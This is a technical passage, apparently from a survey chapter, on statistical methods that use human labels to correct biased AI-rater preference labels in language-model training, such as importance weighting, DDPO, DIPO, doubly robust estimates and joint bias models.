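One can also learn the ratio without computing the probability of any text. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper on scoring finished systems, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compress it to a few dimensions. They then fit a weight function $a$ by minimizing a "Riesz loss", which in its simplest form is the average of $a^2$ over the old data minus twice the average of $a$ over the new data. At a point where the two datasets have densities $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$, the slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $2(p_{\text{old}}\,a - p_{\text{new}})$, which is zero when $a$ equals the density ratio $p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}$.

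Weights based on a few features, like the 3 and 0.5 in the example, stay much smaller than weights based on every token. But feature-based weights give the right correction only if, among pairs with the same features, the label error times the margin has the same average in both datasets. A developer who suspects length bias could weight by length, but this would miss any difference in flattery that length does not predict.

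### How large the weights become

If the new model gives each token of a 200-token response 1.05 times the probability the old model gave it, the whole response is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, times as likely under the new model. If the second response in the pair has the same ratio, the pair's weight is the product of the two, about 300 million. Because the weights average 1, a few enormous weights mean that most of the others are tiny, so most of the human labels have little effect on the result.

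The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are the same. If one of 1,000 pairs has a weight of 500 and the rest each have a weight of 0.5, it is about 4.

For a rough picture, suppose the per-token log-ratios are independent and normally distributed, and each pair has 400 tokens in total. The table shows how quickly 1,000 human labels become less useful as the two models diverge.

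| Standard deviation of the log-ratio per token | Median weight | Expected effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 850 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 370 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 0.0003 | below 1 |

A standard deviation of 0.10 means the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. In the last row, the weights calculated from 1,000 pairs would look better than they are, because the sample would almost certainly miss the rare, very large weights that bring the average up to 1. The correction would then usually be too small and leave much of the rater's bias in place. An average weight far below 1 suggests this has happened.

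Losing effective labels can cancel the benefit of using AI labels. In the earlier example with two error rates, the rater had a label-error variance of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for human labels. With unlimited AI labels and no tuning weight, the variance of the corrected average is about $0.16/n_{\text{eff}}$, compared with $0.25/n$ for human labels alone. The correction therefore helps only if $n_{\text{eff}}$ is above 64% of $n$, which it is not in the second row of the table. This comparison assumes that the human labels need no weights when used alone, as on the uneven pairs.

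### Clipping, normalizing and flattening

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. In the third row of the table, a cap of 10 lowers the weights of fewer than 2% of the pairs and raises the effective sample size from 18 to about 150, but it also reduces the average weight from 1 to 0.72. If the rater's error is 20 points on every pair, the correction then removes only about 14 points. More human labels do not remove this bias unless the cap rises with the number of labels. The pairs that lose weight are also the most typical of the new model, where the correction matters most.

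Xia and colleagues clip the weights in their second method, which recalculates them as the policy trains, but they don't clip them in DDPO. Xu and colleagues clip each ratio to a range around 1.

Self-normalized weights are divided by their own average, so they average exactly 1. If the rater's error is the same on every pair, the correction has the right size on average, however uneven the weights are. Otherwise the correction is biased, but the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n_{\text{eff}}$ and disappears as labels accumulate. Normalizing leaves the weights just as uneven, so with an effective sample size of 18, the measured error still has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 equally weighted labels.

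Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. Ackermann and colleagues used a power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 300 million into 1.02. They also kept every weight below 10 by comparing the new model with a mixture of 90% old model and 10% new model, rather than with the old model alone.

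Their results are only weak evidence that such mild weights help. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a win rate of 59.6% against reference summaries, as judged by a large reward model instead of humans. Retraining the reward model with weights raised this to 68.6% after one round and 71.7% after two. But the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, and that change alone reached 67.5%. Each of these figures comes from a single run. In a separate comparison, powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.4%, with no clear trend.

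### Overlap in long texts

Reweighting can work only if the old model sometimes writes the kinds of response the new one writes. This overlap condition has a weak and a strong form. The weak form requires only that the old model give a positive probability to everything the new model might write. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models always satisfy it, because their output layer gives every token a probability above zero. This is no longer true if the old responses were sampled with a setting that discards unlikely tokens.

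The strong form limits the weights. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is useful only with such a limit, because it is proportional to the largest possible weight divided by $\sqrt n$. If the largest weight doubles, the same bound requires four times as many human labels.

Xia and colleagues assume for DDPO that both the weights and the reference policy's probabilities stay above some constant $\epsilon > 0$. A lower limit on the weights does not stop them from becoming very large. The lower limit on the reference policy is also hard to meet for text, because at most $1/\epsilon$ responses can each have a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Even if only two continuations were possible at each of 200 tokens, there would be about $10^{60}$ responses, so $\epsilon$ could be at most $10^{-60}$. DDPO's bound is proportional to $1/\epsilon$, so it would be too large to be useful for a model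 that writes responses of this length.

A developer can test overlap by measuring the KL divergence $K$ of the new model from the old one, averaged over responses from the new model. The mean squared weight over the old data equals the mean weight over the new data. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least the exponential of the mean log-weight, which is $2K$ for a pair. In large samples, therefore,

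$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \le e^{-2K}.$$

Keeping 100 effective labels out of 1,000 requires $K$ to be at most 1.15, or about 0.006 per token for 200-token responses. Two closely related versions of one model might meet this limit, but a current chatbot and the model behind a 2021 dataset almost certainly would not. Weights based on every token are therefore realistic mainly for very short responses or nearly identical models. In other cases, weights based on a few features are more practical.

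In every published test of DDPO, the human-labelled pairs came from the same source as the AI-labelled pairs, so every weight was 1. These tests therefore do not settle how well the weights work.

### Different prompts and different people

DDPO's weight compares responses to a given prompt and assumes that both datasets draw their prompts from the same distribution. If they don't, the weight must also be multiplied by the prompt's frequency in the AI-labelled data divided by its frequency in the human-labelled data. Suppose 80% of the human-labelled prompts are in English, compared with half of the AI-labelled ones. English prompts then need a weight of 0.625 and the others a weight of 2.5, which leaves an effective sample size of 64% of $n$. This correction matters if the rater's error varies with language, as the results of Cai and colleagues suggest it does. Since no model generates the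 prompts, the developer has to estimate their frequencies from features such as language or topic.

The annotators may also differ from the model's intended users. Suppose 40% of people over 50 prefer the longer answer, compared with 60% of younger people. If a fifth of the annotators are over 50, 56% of annotators prefer the longer answer. If three fifths of the users are over 50, 48% of users do. DDPO would correct the AI labels towards the annotators' 56% and train the model to favour longer answers, even though most of its users prefer shorter ones.

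Guerdan and colleagues include both the text and the rater's characteristics in the density ratio. They also divide by the probability that a person completes the rating, because crowdworkers may skip highly sensitive material. If annotators rate only half of the sensitive items they are shown, each of those ratings counts twice.

Their estimator has the same structure as DDPO's correction but uses a model's predictions of human ratings in place of the AI labels. It is doubly robust with respect to these predictions and the weights. In simulations, its confidence intervals remained valid under sampling bias that was too strong for standard prediction-powered methods.

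These weights require a record of who gave each label. They also assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text the same way in both groups. Reweighting therefore cannot correct for differences in the annotators' instructions or in their unrecorded characteristics.

### Drawing the pairs at random

A developer who can afford some new labels can more simply draw pairs at random from the AI-labelled pool and have people label them. Every pair then has the same chance of selection, so the human-labelled and AI-labelled sets have the same distribution of prompts and responses. All the weights are therefore equal, and the developer doesn't need to estimate a density ratio or clip the weights.

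Pham and colleagues generally choose pairs for human labelling at random. They report little gain from weights that vary between pairs, though they give no figures and their work concerns images. Little gain is expected with random selection, because the correct weight is constant and any variation in the estimated weights is noise.

A small random sample can be more useful than a large old dataset. In the third row of the table, 18 newly labelled pairs would measure the rater's error about as precisely as 1,000 old ones. The developer could then use the old labels to train the rater or choose its prompt, since they would no longer be needed to measure its error. A developer can also deliberately give some pairs a higher chance of selection. The weights would then be unequal again, but the selection probabilities would be known.

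Random selection of pairs does not make the annotators representative of the users. If annotators skip some of the selected pairs, the labelled pairs are no longer a random sample. The developer therefore still has to recruit representative annotators and record which pairs they skip.

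## Correcting an estimated win rate instead of a reward-based loss

DDPO and DeDPO inherit two limits from DPO. They describe human preferences by a reward, and they compare responses only within a fixed set of pairs. A developer can avoid both limits by correcting the quantity that IPO maximizes, the policy's win rate against the reference policy. If the policy in training writes a response $y$ and the reference policy writes $y'$, the win rate is the probability that a human prefers $y$:

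$$p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(x, y, y')\big].$$

A policy identical to the reference policy has a win rate of 50%.

Suppose every response is either long or short. People prefer the long one 66% of the time when the lengths differ, and they are indifferent between responses of the same length. The reference policy writes long responses half the time, and the policy in training always writes long ones. Half of the comparisons between the two policies are long against long, with a win rate of 50%, and the other half are long against short, with a win rate of 66%, so the trained policy's overall win rate is 58%. An AI rater that picks the long response over the short one 90% of the time, and is otherwise unbiased, would estimate this win rate at 70%.

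The rater's bias also changes which policy is optimal. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{h/\beta}$, where $h$ is each response's win rate, used in place of a reward. Long responses win 58% of the time and short ones 42%, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of writing a long response rise by a factor of $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. The best policy therefore writes long responses 83% of the time. With the rater's figures of 70% and 30%, the factor would be about 55 and the share 98%.

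### Three ways to estimate the win rate

In the direct method, the two policies generate responses and a preference model compares them. The estimated win rate is the average of the model's preference probabilities. If an AI rater serves as the preference model, this method needs no human labels, but the estimate (70% in the example) contains the rater's full bias.

Importance weighting uses only human labels. In their work on doubly robust alignment, Xu and colleagues consider pairs in which the reference policy wrote both responses. Let $w_1 = \pi(y_1 \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)$, and define $w_2$ in the same way for the second response. The estimate is the average over the human-labelled pairs of

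$$\tfrac12\big[w_1 Z + w_2 (1 - Z)\big].$$

Each pair contributes half the density ratio of the winning response, and the estimate is the average of these contributions. The ratio adjusts for how often the new policy would have written the winner, and the loser is treated as the reference policy's response. In the example, the ratio is 2 for long responses and 0 for short ones. Among 1,000 human-labelled pairs, about 250 contain two long responses, so a long response wins all of them. Another 500 contain one of each, and the long response wins 330. Each of these 580 wins contributes 1 and the other pairs contribute 0, so the estimate is 58%. It is correct on average without a preference model, but a few very large ratios can dominate it.

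The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct one and uses the human labels to correct it. For a preference model $\hat g$, it averages

$$\tfrac12 \sum_{a=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(x, y, y_a)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,(w_1 - w_2)\,\big[Z - \hat g(x, y_1, y_2)\big].$$

If the preference model is correct, the second term averages to zero, even with wrong weights. If the weights are correct, the second term on average exactly cancels the error in the direct estimate. The estimate is therefore correct in the limit if either the preference model or the weights are correct.

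In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) had earlier built a similar estimate for single texts with numerical ratings. They point out that crowdsourcing projects usually assign texts to annotators at random, so the developer knows the sampling probabilities, and therefore one of the two parts is always correct.

Xu and colleagues' main theorem gives the mean squared error with $n$ human-labelled pairs. Let $e_g$ be the root-mean-square error of the preference model and $e_\pi$ the root-mean-square relative error of the estimated reference policy. If the density ratios are bounded and both models come from separate data, the mean squared error is

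$$\frac{V}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{e_g}{n}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{e_\pi}{n}\right) + O\!\left(e_g^2\, e_\pi^2\right),$$

where $V/n$ is the smallest error that is achievable in large samples. The last term is the squared bias. The bias itself is thus at most of the order of the product $e_g e_\pi$. If the preference model is off by 0.2 and the reference policy by 10%, the product is 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The direct method could be off by the full 20 points.

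To test this, Xu and colleagues generated film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to define the true preferences, so that they knew the correct win rate. In some runs they replaced the preference model with random numbers between 0 and 1, the reference policy with its version from before fine-tuning, or both. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,000 labelled pairs, the typical error was 2 percentage points when the preference model and reference policy were both correct, 9 when only the reference policy was wrong, 13 when only the preference model was wrong, and 21 when both were wrong.

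The ordering fits the theory, but one of the trends does not. With the wrong preference model and the correct reference policy, the error should approach zero as the number of labels grows. It fell from 16 points at 500 pairs to 13 at 2,000 and then barely changed, probably because the density ratios were clipped at 100.

Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a model to maximize the doubly robust estimate minus a KL penalty. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini rated DRPO's summaries better than robust DPO's 65.0% of the time, better than conservative DPO's 63.5% of the time, and better than IPO's 98.5% of the time. IPO pursues the same objective as DRPO, so the last figure suggests that the IPO run, which used default settings, went badly. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, a DRPO model trained on dialogue did about as well as the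 noise-robust versions of DPO.

These training results provide little evidence about biased AI labels. The preference labels came from people, and the researchers trained each preference model on the same dataset as the policy.

### The DIPO algorithm

Xia and colleagues adapt the doubly robust estimate to AI labels in their second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO). The AI rater takes the place of the preference model, and the human labels supply the weighted residual. Another model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, may have written the human-labelled responses, so each weight now covers both responses in a pair:

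$$w_1 = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The corrected win rate is the rater's direct estimate minus its weighted error on the human-labelled pairs:

$$\hat p_{\text{DIPO}} = \hat p_{\text{direct}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat Z_i - Z_i)\,(w_{1,i} - w_{2,i}).$$

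In the example, the direct estimate is 70%. Suppose the reference policy wrote the responses in the 1,000 human-labelled pairs. Pairs of equal length have $w_1 = w_2$ and add nothing to the residual. On the 500 mixed pairs, the rater picks the long response 450 times and people pick it 330 times. Each of the 120 extra picks adds $\frac{1}{2{,}000} \times 2 = 0.001$ to the residual. The weighted residual is 12 points, and subtracting it from the direct estimate gives a corrected win rate of 58%.

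Training proceeds as follows:

1. The rater labels all the human-labelled pairs, and the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy.
2. The developer draws a batch of prompts. The current policy writes one new response to each prompt, and the reference policy writes two.
3. The rater compares the policy's response with each of the two reference responses. If the rater gives only verdicts, it repeats each comparison several times, and the share of wins serves as the probability. The batch average is the direct estimate.
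4. For every human-labelled pair, the developer recomputes $w_1$ and $w_2$ under the current policy and clips them to a fixed range.
5. The developer computes the weighted residual and subtracts it from the direct estimate.
6. A gradient step changes the policy to raise the corrected win rate minus the KL penalty, and the process returns to step 2.

The direct part of the gradient raises the probability of newly written responses in proportion to how often the rater prefers them. The residual part acts only on pairs where the human and the rater disagree. It raises the probability of the human's choice and lowers that of the rater's, each in proportion to its weight.

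Fresh sampling matters because the win rate depends on the responses the current policy writes. The rater can judge new responses immediately, so the direct estimate needs no weights. However, every step requires three new responses and at least two comparisons per prompt, and Xia and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data to save time. Lin and colleagues avoid repeated generation by sampling texts once from a fixed model and reweighting them as the policy changes. This takes less computation, but both parts of the estimate then depend on density ratios.

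The residual also fails to correct a constant bias toward the response shown first. Suppose the rater gives the first response an extra 5 points, and the developer always shows the policy's response first. The direct estimate is then 5 points too high. On the human-labelled pairs, the same error multiplies $w_1 - w_2$, which averages zero, so it adds nothing to the residual on average. Showing the responses in random order avoids the problem.

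### Why the weights worsen during training

DDPO's weights compare two fixed models, so they stay the same throughout training. DIPO's weights contain the current policy and change at every step.

If the reference policy generated the human-labelled pairs, every weight is 1 at the start of training and the residual is exactly zero. No correction is needed yet, because the policy and the reference policy are identical and each wins half the time. As the policy learns, human labels on responses that have become much less likely lose their weight, while a few labels on responses that have become more likely gain a great deal.

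The KL divergence $K$ of the policy from the reference policy limits how many labels remain useful. Only one response in each weight now has a changing ratio, so the earlier limit on the effective sample size becomes

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \le e^{-K}.$$

In the example, $K = \log 2$ and exactly half the labels remain effective. Of 1,000 labels, at most 370 remain effective at $K = 1$, at most 50 at $K = 3$, and at most 7 at $K = 5$. If another model wrote the labelled responses, the weights are uneven from the start.

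The penalty coefficient $\beta$ limits how far the policy can move. A policy that improves on the reference policy's penalized objective satisfies $p(\pi) - \beta K > \frac12$, so its divergence $K$ is below $(p(\pi) - \frac12)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy with a 90% win rate can have a divergence of up to 4. At that distance, at most 18 of 1,000 labels would remain effective. A larger $\beta$ makes the correction more reliable but keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

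The policy can also exploit the correction by memorizing single pairs, as it can with DDPO. Suppose a person and the rater disagree about one pair, and the person prefers a 200-token response. If training raises the probability of each of its tokens by 4%, the response becomes about 2,500 times as likely. With 1,000 human-labelled pairs, this one pair then adds more than 120 percentage points to the estimated win rate, taking it far above 100%.

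Clipping prevents this. A cap of 2.5 limits the same pair's contribution to about an eighth of a point. But in the long-and-short example, a cap of 1.5 would also shrink the residual from 12 points to 9 and give a win rate of 61%.

Once a weight exceeds the cap, small changes in the policy no longer affect the clipped value. If the software takes the gradient through the clip, that gradient is zero and the pair stops correcting the policy. Xu and colleagues avoid this by treating the clipped ratio as a constant and multiplying it by the gradient of the response's log-probability, so the pair still influences the policy with limited strength. They clipped the ratio to between 0.04 and 2.5, which is a narrow range for whole responses, so the correction is probably partial for many pairs.

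### The claim of statistical efficiency

Xia and colleagues claim that DIPO's estimate is not only correct on average but also as precise as any estimate can be. The argument uses the efficient influence function, which gives the contribution of a single labelled pair to the best possible estimate. For the win rate, that contribution is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g(x, y, y')\big] + \tfrac12\,(w_1 - w_2)\,\big[Z - g(x, y_1, y_2)\big],$$

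minus the overall win rate. The variance of $\psi$ divided by $n$ is the semiparametric efficiency bound, the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimate from $n$ human-labelled pairs can reach in large samples. "Semiparametric" means that the bound does not assume a formula for human preferences, such as Bradley-Terry.

The first part of $\psi$ is the win rate on one prompt, which varies between prompts. DIPO averages it over many AI-labelled prompts, so this variation adds almost no noise. The second part is the randomness of individual human votes, which only more human labels can reduce.

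Theorem 2 of the paper shows how close DIPO comes to this ideal. It writes the estimate as the sum of four parts:

- the average human preference probability over the fresh comparisons, which is centred on the correct win rate;
- the weighted noise in the human labels, $Z - g$;
- the weighted noise in the AI labels, which disappears if the rater reports exact probabilities instead of single verdicts;
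- a remainder that depends on the errors in the rater's probabilities and in the estimate of $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

The remainder contains a term of order $e_g/\sqrt n$ and a term of order $e_g e_\pi$, where $e_g$ is now the error of the rater's preference probabilities and $e_\pi$ is the error of the estimated $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The theorem also assumes that the density ratios lie inside the clipping range, where clipping has no effect, but this assumption is unlikely to hold for long responses.

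By Corollary 1, DIPO has a smaller mean squared error than IPO with human labels alone, and it attains the efficiency bound when AI labels far outnumber human ones. The corollary requires that $e_g$ and $e_\pi$ both approach zero as the data grow and that their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

### Precision with a rater that stays biased

A pretrained rater does not meet the first requirement. If it picks the long response 90% of the time and people pick it 66% of the time, its error is 24 points whether there are 1,000 human labels or a million, because the labels are used only to measure the error, not to change the rater.

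The correction still works on average if the weights are right, but the estimate is no longer efficient. The term of order $e_g/\sqrt n$ now shrinks at the same rate as the noise in the human labels, so it never becomes negligible beside it. When the developer knows $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the rater reports probabilities, the extra variance is

$$\frac1n \,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\tfrac12\,(w_1 - w_2)\,(\tilde g - g)\right].$$

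The extra variance is zero only if the weighted bias is the same on every pair. In the example, the bias affects only the 500 mixed pairs, so the extra variance is $0.0144/n$. The table compares several estimates, all centred on 58%, for 1,000 human labels and unlimited AI labels.

| Preference probability for "long beats short" | Variance × n | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (importance weighting alone) | 0.244 | 1.56 |
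| Rater's single verdicts | 0.172 | 1.31 |
| Rater's probability, 0.90 | 0.127 | 1.13 |
| Constant guess, 0.50 | 0.119 | 1.09 |
| Correct probability, 0.66 | 0.112 | 1.06 |

DIPO's variance is 13% above the bound with the rater's probabilities and 53% above it with single verdicts. More labels do not reduce either percentage.

The constant guess uses no AI rater. It assumes that people are indifferent on every pair and uses the human labels to correct that assumption. It is still slightly more precise than the corrected rater, because 0.50 is closer to 0.66 than 0.90 is. As with DDPO, the corrected estimate can therefore be less precise than one from human labels alone. Lin and colleagues find, in a related result for numerical ratings, that the doubly robust estimate beats pure weighting if the developer generates enough texts and the rating model predicts better than a constant.

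A lasting bias also makes errors in the weights more harmful. If the rater is always wrong by some fixed amount, Corollary 1 requires the error in the estimated $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A model fitted to the responses in the same $n$ pairs would not normally improve that quickly. Because the developer already knows that the rater is wrong, double robustness can ensure a correct estimate only if the weights are correct.

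One possible response is to give the rater less influence. The variant DIPO+ does this by adding a win rate estimated from human labels alone to the corrected estimate. Xia and colleagues gave both estimates the same weight in their experiments. The sum then estimates twice the win rate, so the KL penalty is half as strong relative to the preference signal. Comparing DIPO and DIPO+ at the same $\beta$ therefore also compares two penalty strengths.

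A developer can address the cause more directly by using human labels to learn what the rater's answers mean. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do this when ranking finished models. They train a classifier to predict human preferences, with the rater's prediction as one of its inputs. The classifier can rely on the rater's prediction if it is informative and learn to ignore it otherwise. They then apply the doubly robust correction to the classifier's cross-fitted predictions.

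The error of such a classifier can approach zero as human labels accumulate, as Corollary 1 requires. In the example, the classifier only has to learn that the rater's 0.90 corresponds to a human 0.66. If it trained on just 500 of the 1,000 human-labelled pairs, about 250 of them would be mixed, and the learned probability would have a standard error of 0.03. This would raise the variance less than 1% above the bound.

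The residual is still necessary after this recalibration. In simulations with known preferences, Frauen and colleagues used the same classifier to estimate each model's average win rate against the others, with and without the residual. The 95% confidence intervals contained the correct values in 94 to 97% of runs with the residual, but in only 15 to 20% without it. More accurate raters also reduced the error of the corrected rankings.

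This approach is harder to use during training. Frauen and colleagues give more weight to human labels for pairs of models that people were less likely to compare, and the developer often controls that probability. They warn that even these weights become unstable when some pairs are very unlikely to be selected. DIPO instead needs density ratios for whole responses, and its policy keeps moving towards responses that no human has labelled. A classifier fitted to the old responses has to extrapolate to the new ones, and the human labels become less and less informative about its mistakes there.

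## Modelling the rater's bias and choosing what to label

Residual correction doesn't require a theory of why the rater errs. A developer who expects particular biases, such as a preference for long answers or for the first response, can instead include them in a model of the rater and estimate how strong each one is. The developer can also use this model to identify which pairs are most worth labelling.

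### A joint model of human and AI labels

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, model the two kinds of label together:

$$\log\frac{g}{1-g} = X\cdot\theta, \qquad \log\frac{\tilde g}{1-\tilde g} = X\cdot\theta + W\cdot a.$$

$X$ lists the differences between the two responses in features that people may care about, such as accuracy, and $\theta$ holds the weight people give to each. $W$ lists features that may bias the rater, which could include the difference in length, or a constant 1 for a habit of picking the first response. $a$ holds the strength of each bias, so $W \cdot a$ is the log-odds bias $b$ from earlier, written as a sum with one term for each source of bias.

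The developer fits $\theta$ and $a$ together by minimizing

$$\sum_{\text{human}} \ell(X\cdot\theta,\, Z) \;+\; \sum_{\text{AI}} \ell(X\cdot\theta + W\cdot a,\, \hat Z),$$

and then discards $a$ and uses only the human reward. In the running example, where only the rater favours long answers, a length bias of 0.85 explains the AI labels completely, so the human weight on length stays at zero.

This loss is never negative, and it lacks the extreme targets that make DDPO and DeDPO easy to overfit. But the joint model is right only if $W$ describes the bias correctly, whereas residual correction allows any pattern of error. A language model's margin $m$ could replace $X \cdot \theta$, but Du and colleagues fit only linear rewards on fixed features.

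### What AI labels can separate

Length can appear in both $X$ and $W$, because people may care about it too. AI labels then determine only the sum of its two weights, not how much of that sum is human preference and how much is the rater's bias.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved this for a common model in which every response has its own quality score and the rater adds a bonus for length or elaborate wording. They also checked it on 48 sets of real AI judgments. When they changed the bonus and refitted the quality scores, the likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

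Software may still report an estimate of the bonus, because Bayesian versions of the model penalize large parameters. The estimate then counts any part of the rater's preference that rises and falls with length as bias. This is correct only if good answers are on average no longer than bad ones.

Xu and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption. They built sets of 30 answers in which elaborate wording was unrelated to correctness, and had fifteen raters compare them. With the correction, the share of the top five answers identified rose by 20 to 32 percentage points for five of the cheaper raters, although only two of these had enough data for a significant result. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that people scored higher when they were longer, the correction lowered the share of top summaries identified from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction stopped helping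 once the correlation between quality and wording reached 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

One remedy is to write the same content in a short and an elaborate version and have the rater compare the two. The quality score cancels, so the labels measure the bonus directly. But this works only because the statistical model assumes that both versions have the same quality. If people also prefer the elaborate version, the method counts their preference as bias. This is a real risk, because in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human judges liked lists nearly as much as the AI models did. Human labels on the same pairs would show whether people share the rater's preference.

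Position bias is easier to isolate, because a developer can change the order of two responses without changing either one. Cai and colleagues model a rater's log-odds for the response shown first as the difference between the two responses' scores plus a position effect $c$. In the earlier example, the rater's log-odds for A were 2 when A came first and 0 when A came second. Their average, 1, is the score difference without position bias, and half their difference, also 1, is $c$. Averaging the probabilities instead gave log-odds of only 0.80.

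The position bias $c$ can be determined without swapping every pair. If the rater sees A before B, B before C and C before A, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves $3c$. But if a new model's answer always comes first and an old model's second, higher scores for the new models would explain the labels as well as position bias would. Cai and colleagues give an exact test for whether a set of comparisons determines $c$.

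### What human labels add

Human labels depend on $\theta$ and not on $a$, so they can separate a human preference from a rater's bias. This works only if the human-labelled pairs vary in every feature that $W$ can imitate. If both responses in every human-labelled pair have the same length, the human weight on length remains unknown.

With very few human labels, a developer may be able to decide only whether a correction helps at all. Xu and colleagues apply the correction if the corrected model agrees with a small trusted set at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested this rule on 60 sets of comparisons, drawing 100 different trusted samples for each. With 10 or more trusted labels, the rule never led to a harmful correction, which puts the failure rate below about 6% of sets. But even with 40 trusted labels, it led to a helpful correction being applied only 59% of the time. The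 trusted labels may come from a stronger AI rater, but the rule would then miss any bias that the two raters share.

Cai and colleagues instead use human labels to rank models. Ranking 20 models from human labels alone requires estimating 19 score differences. If the human scores are a multiple of the raters' consensus scores, only that multiple has to be estimated. With $n$ human labels, their theory predicts an expected excess log loss of about $19/(2n)$ without the consensus and $1/(2n) + \Delta$ with it, where $\Delta$ is the extra loss from assuming that people agree with the consensus. Human labels alone are better once $n\Delta$ exceeds 9, which takes about 900 labels if $\Delta = 0.01$.

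Nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, so they add the human and AI log losses with an adjustable weight and choose the weight for which the fitted model best predicts held-out human labels. On Chatbot Arena, with only 2,000 AI judgments and a fixed consensus, the ranking hardly improved as they added human labels. With the adjustable weight, the ranking kept improving because the human labels could also change the consensus.

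### When the bias features are wrong

If $W$ leaves out one of the rater's biases, that bias ends up in $\theta$. Suppose the rater favours flattery, $W$ contains only length, and flattering answers also tend to be friendlier. Part of the flattery bias then appears in $\theta$ as a human preference for friendliness.

Du and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 3,840 human labels and 3,840 AI labels. People were indifferent on every pair, and the rater picked the first response 60% of the time. The right $W$ is therefore a constant. The table gives 3,840 times the loss in KL-penalized reward from using the fitted reward.

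| Bias features in the model | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 27.6 |
| The constant | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| The constant and one unnecessary feature | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Six features, enough to imitate every human preference | 4.00 | 4.02 |

With six features, the AI labels provide no information about $\theta$, so the last row also gives the loss from using human labels alone. Leaving out the bias produced nearly seven times that loss, even though the model without it predicted the lowest loss. Including one unnecessary feature raised the loss by only 9%. A developer who is unsure whether a bias exists should therefore usually include it, as long as the listed biases cannot together explain everything in the AI labels.

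### How much information the bias costs

Even a correct $W$ has a cost, because AI labels spent on estimating $a$ tell less about $\theta$. Take one human feature and one bias feature, and let $t = \tilde g(1 - \tilde g)$ be the variance of an AI label. Changing $\theta$ by $h$ and $a$ by $u$ from their best values lowers the expected log-likelihood per AI label by about

$$\tfrac12\left(A h^2 + 2 C h u + D u^2\right),$$

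where $A$, $C$ and $D$ are the averages of $tX^2$, $tXW$ and $tW^2$ over the AI-labelled pairs. If the bias is known, $u = 0$ and each label carries information $A$ about $\theta$. If it is unknown, a change in $a$ can partly offset a change in $\theta$. The best offset is $u = -(C/D)h$, which leaves $\tfrac12(A - C^2/D)h^2$. The effective information is therefore

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - \frac{C^2}{D}.$$

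With $A = D = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, this is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, so 1,000 AI labels carry as much information about human preferences as 190 unbiased ones. The standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be if the bias were known. At $C = 0.5$, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to 750 unbiased ones, and at $C = 0.99$, to only 20. With several features, $A$, $C$ and $D$ are matrices, and the formula becomes $A - C D^{-1} C^\top$.

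Random ordering makes $C$ close to zero for position bias. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of $X$ but leaves the constant in $W$ unchanged, so their products roughly cancel. Swapping does not help with length bias, because it reverses the signs of both $X$ and $W$ and so leaves their product unchanged.

### Selecting pairs for the AI rater

Since $C$ is an average over the AI-labelled pairs, a developer can reduce the loss of information by choosing different pairs. But this choice can also make a well-calibrated rater miscalibrated. Suppose a rater gives a 70% probability that people prefer the first response on both coding and chat pairs, while people actually prefer it 80% of the time on coding pairs and 60% of the time on chat pairs. The rater is calibrated on an even mix. If the developer selects 90% chat pairs, people prefer the first response 62% of the time, so the rater's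 estimate is 8 points too high.

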